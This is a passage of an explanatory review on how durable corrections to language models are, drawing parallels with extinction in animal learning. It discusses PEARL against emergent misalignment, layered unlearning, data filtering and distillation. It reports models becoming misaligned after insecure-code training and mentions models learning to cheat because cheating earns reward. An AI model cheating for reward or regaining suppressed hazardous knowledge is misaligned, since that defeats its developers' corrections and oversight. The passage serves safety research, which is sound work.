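Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage, A, is positive and less probable if A is negative. If three answers earn +1 and one earns −1, A is about +0.58 for each good answer and −1.73 for the bad one. If all four earn +1, A is 0 for every answer, so their rewards provide no training signal. Further training therefore does little to reduce the fault once the model nearly always behaves well.

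PEARL gets around this by starting some answers in the middle of the old behavior:

1. The researchers collect bad answers from the faulty model.
2. They cut these answers off at random points.
3. The model being corrected writes several continuations of each fragment, as well as several answers from scratch.
4. Each continuation earns a reward for its own content, and training compares it only with continuations of the same fragment.

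The model thus practices in situations it would rarely reach on its own once the fault became uncommon. PEARL kept the rate of emergent misalignment below 2 percent even after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code. The same language model had supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so the researchers also tried three other graders, which gave rates of at most 1.4 percent. On 48 new questions, the rate was at most 2 percent.

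He, Jiang and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. The first was that PEARL generates more answers per prompt than ordinary reinforcement learning, but when both methods had 24 answers per prompt, the rates after 18,000 examples were still 0.12 percent for PEARL and 1.50 percent for the ordinary method. The second was that exposure to bad fragments is enough. To test this, they used a supervised version in which the model learned to follow each fragment with a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer. This protected it little better than plain supervised fine-tuning, with hint-following back at 35.4 percent after 2,000 examples and misalignment at 12.5 percent after 18,000. It seems to matter that the model works out for itself how to recover from a bad fragment.

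PEARL was less durable than supervised fine-tuning in one case, hint-following in Qwen3-4B. The two methods were equal, at about 7.5 percent, after training on 500 examples of the old behavior, but supervised fine-tuning was more durable after 2,000. The researchers suggest this is because its training data targeted the hints directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the data were just as direct for GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL was more durable.

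The method resembles extinction carried out in several contexts. A half-written bad answer is a separate context, and a correction learned from clean prompts may not carry over to it. Using two fragments per prompt instead of one made the suppression more durable when the model wrote eight continuations from each, but less durable when it wrote four, so extra contexts helped only with enough practice in each. The method also resembles Bouton's occasional pairings during extinction, which attach the new learning to events that would otherwise revive the old response.

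Weaker original learning may contribute to the result, as it may with extinction in several contexts. But a stronger or broader correction must be at least part of the reason, because the PEARL model became misaligned far more slowly than a model that had never had the fault.

### Suppression as added inhibition

If corrections work by adding inhibition, it should be possible to manipulate that inhibition. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that a model that relearns some of the facts it has lost often recovers the rest, as Stone and Jupp's simple networks did. Qian and colleagues propose that unlearning adds a single context-dependent inhibitor for everything removed, so relearning any part of the material disables the inhibitor for all of it.

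Their method tries to create several inhibitors instead. It divides the material into sets A, B and C and proceeds in stages:

1. Training removes A while preserving B and C.
2. Training removes A and B while preserving C.
3. Training removes all three.

Whatever suppresses A after the first stage must have no effect on B or C. If the model later relearns B, it should therefore also recover C, which shares an inhibitor with B, but A should stay suppressed.

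In a simple classifier with two sets, A and B, ordinary unlearning cut accuracy on A to 2 percent, and relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93 percent. After layered unlearning, relearning B restored it only to 30 percent. Qian and colleagues then tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent.

| Set relearned | Set tested | Accuracy after ordinary unlearning | Accuracy after layered unlearning |
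|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |

As predicted, relearning a later set did little to restore an earlier one, but relearning an earlier set restored later ones as much as before. When the retraining used a different format, relearning C brought A back to 36 percent, still below the 50 percent seen after ordinary unlearning.

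This pattern may also arise because A received more unlearning, since training removes A in all three stages and C only in the last. Qian and colleagues reply that standard methods do not find the same solutions however long they train. Two other results favor separate inhibitors. In a small transformer that learned letter sequences, layering protected both sets about equally, and on the hazardous-knowledge questions, a second unlearning method gave partial protection in both directions. However, layering is hard to scale because the model has to tell every pair of sets apart, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three sets to 45 with ten.

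Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tried to prevent the inhibition from forming. They argue that ordinary unlearning takes a shortcut by turning parameters that did not promote the unwanted output into suppressors. To estimate whether a parameter promotes the output, they multiply its value by the gradient of the output's log probability with respect to that parameter. Their method nearly freezes the parameters that do not promote the output, so that unlearning has to weaken the ones that do.

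The two-cue Rescorla-Wagner calculation shows why this could work. If chamber B could not have acquired negative strength, the whole correction would have gone to the cue, and ten unrewarded trials would have reduced the cue's strength to 0.03 instead of 0.49.

With the restriction, a model with 3 billion parameters refused 91.0 percent of harmful requests after unlearning and 88.6 percent after further training. Without it, the rate fell from 90.5 to 81.2 percent. A version that restricted parameters at random started lower, at 82.1 percent, but lost only 2.5 points, so some of the durability may come from limiting changes in general, whichever parameters they affect.

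The wording of the training data can also determine what a correction suppresses. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn the names of invented authors, using questions and answers with a fixed wording. This mostly suppressed the stock phrases in the answers, and the names came back easily in later training. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways, unlearning suppressed the names and the phrases about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning with the rephrased questions, the names no longer returned in the same test.

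This also resembles extinction in several contexts, and here a measurement suggests that variety made more of the correction act on the content itself. Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse questions recovered the removed content more readily than models that had undergone unlearning.

### Fresh networks and filtered data

These methods slow the return of old learning, but they leave the original network in place. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning. Unlike animal experimenters, developers can also move the wanted behavior into a new network, or train a network from the start without the unwanted material.

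Distillation moves behavior into a new network by training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress a model's Korean, or its multiplication and division, and then trained a student with random initial parameters to copy the suppressed model. The students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. The student receives only the teacher's outputs, so anything that survives in the teacher without affecting those outputs has no obvious way to reach the student.

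The quality of the first step affects how well the students resist relearning. In arithmetic, the method with the weakest results left its teacher with 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep solving and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to stop solving. The best method left its teacher with 80 percent and 1.3 percent, and its students resisted relearning better.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They compute the damaged parameters as

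θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its size. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1, the result is a new random network. Values in between give a choice of how much to pay for durability, since more damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the models were as resistant as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. The researchers had to label only 0.01 percent of the original training data.

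The procedure worked less well on hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by almost 5 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used very little data compared with the original training.

They tested only abilities. A student learns to copy what its teacher does on the distillation inputs, so if those inputs contain a cue that still triggers a fault in the teacher, the student could learn the fault too. Distillation should therefore work better against a fault that the teacher never shows on those inputs than against one that only looks rare.

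Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats from the data. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training and did not measurably reduce general abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

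The more informative test for retargeting used unrelated text from Wikipedia. Training on this text quickly restored the hazardous knowledge in models that had learned it and then had it suppressed, but did not change the scores of the filtered models, which provide the untrained comparison that the hint-following experiment lacked. Because those scores did not change, the Wikipedia text cannot have taught the knowledge and must have revived something that had survived suppression. For knowledge, at least, this is good evidence of a counterpart to spontaneous recovery.

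*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words or word pieces from training data works better than removing whole documents, and that the advantage of filtering grows with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had yet tested how well the effects of filtering survive retraining in models of biological sequences, where developers already rely on it.

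Filtering training data seems much less useful against tendencies than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. An objective is probably closer to such a tendency than to a fact. If a model learns to cheat because cheating earns reward, there may be no documents to remove, and its developers would have to find and change the tasks that rewarded cheating.
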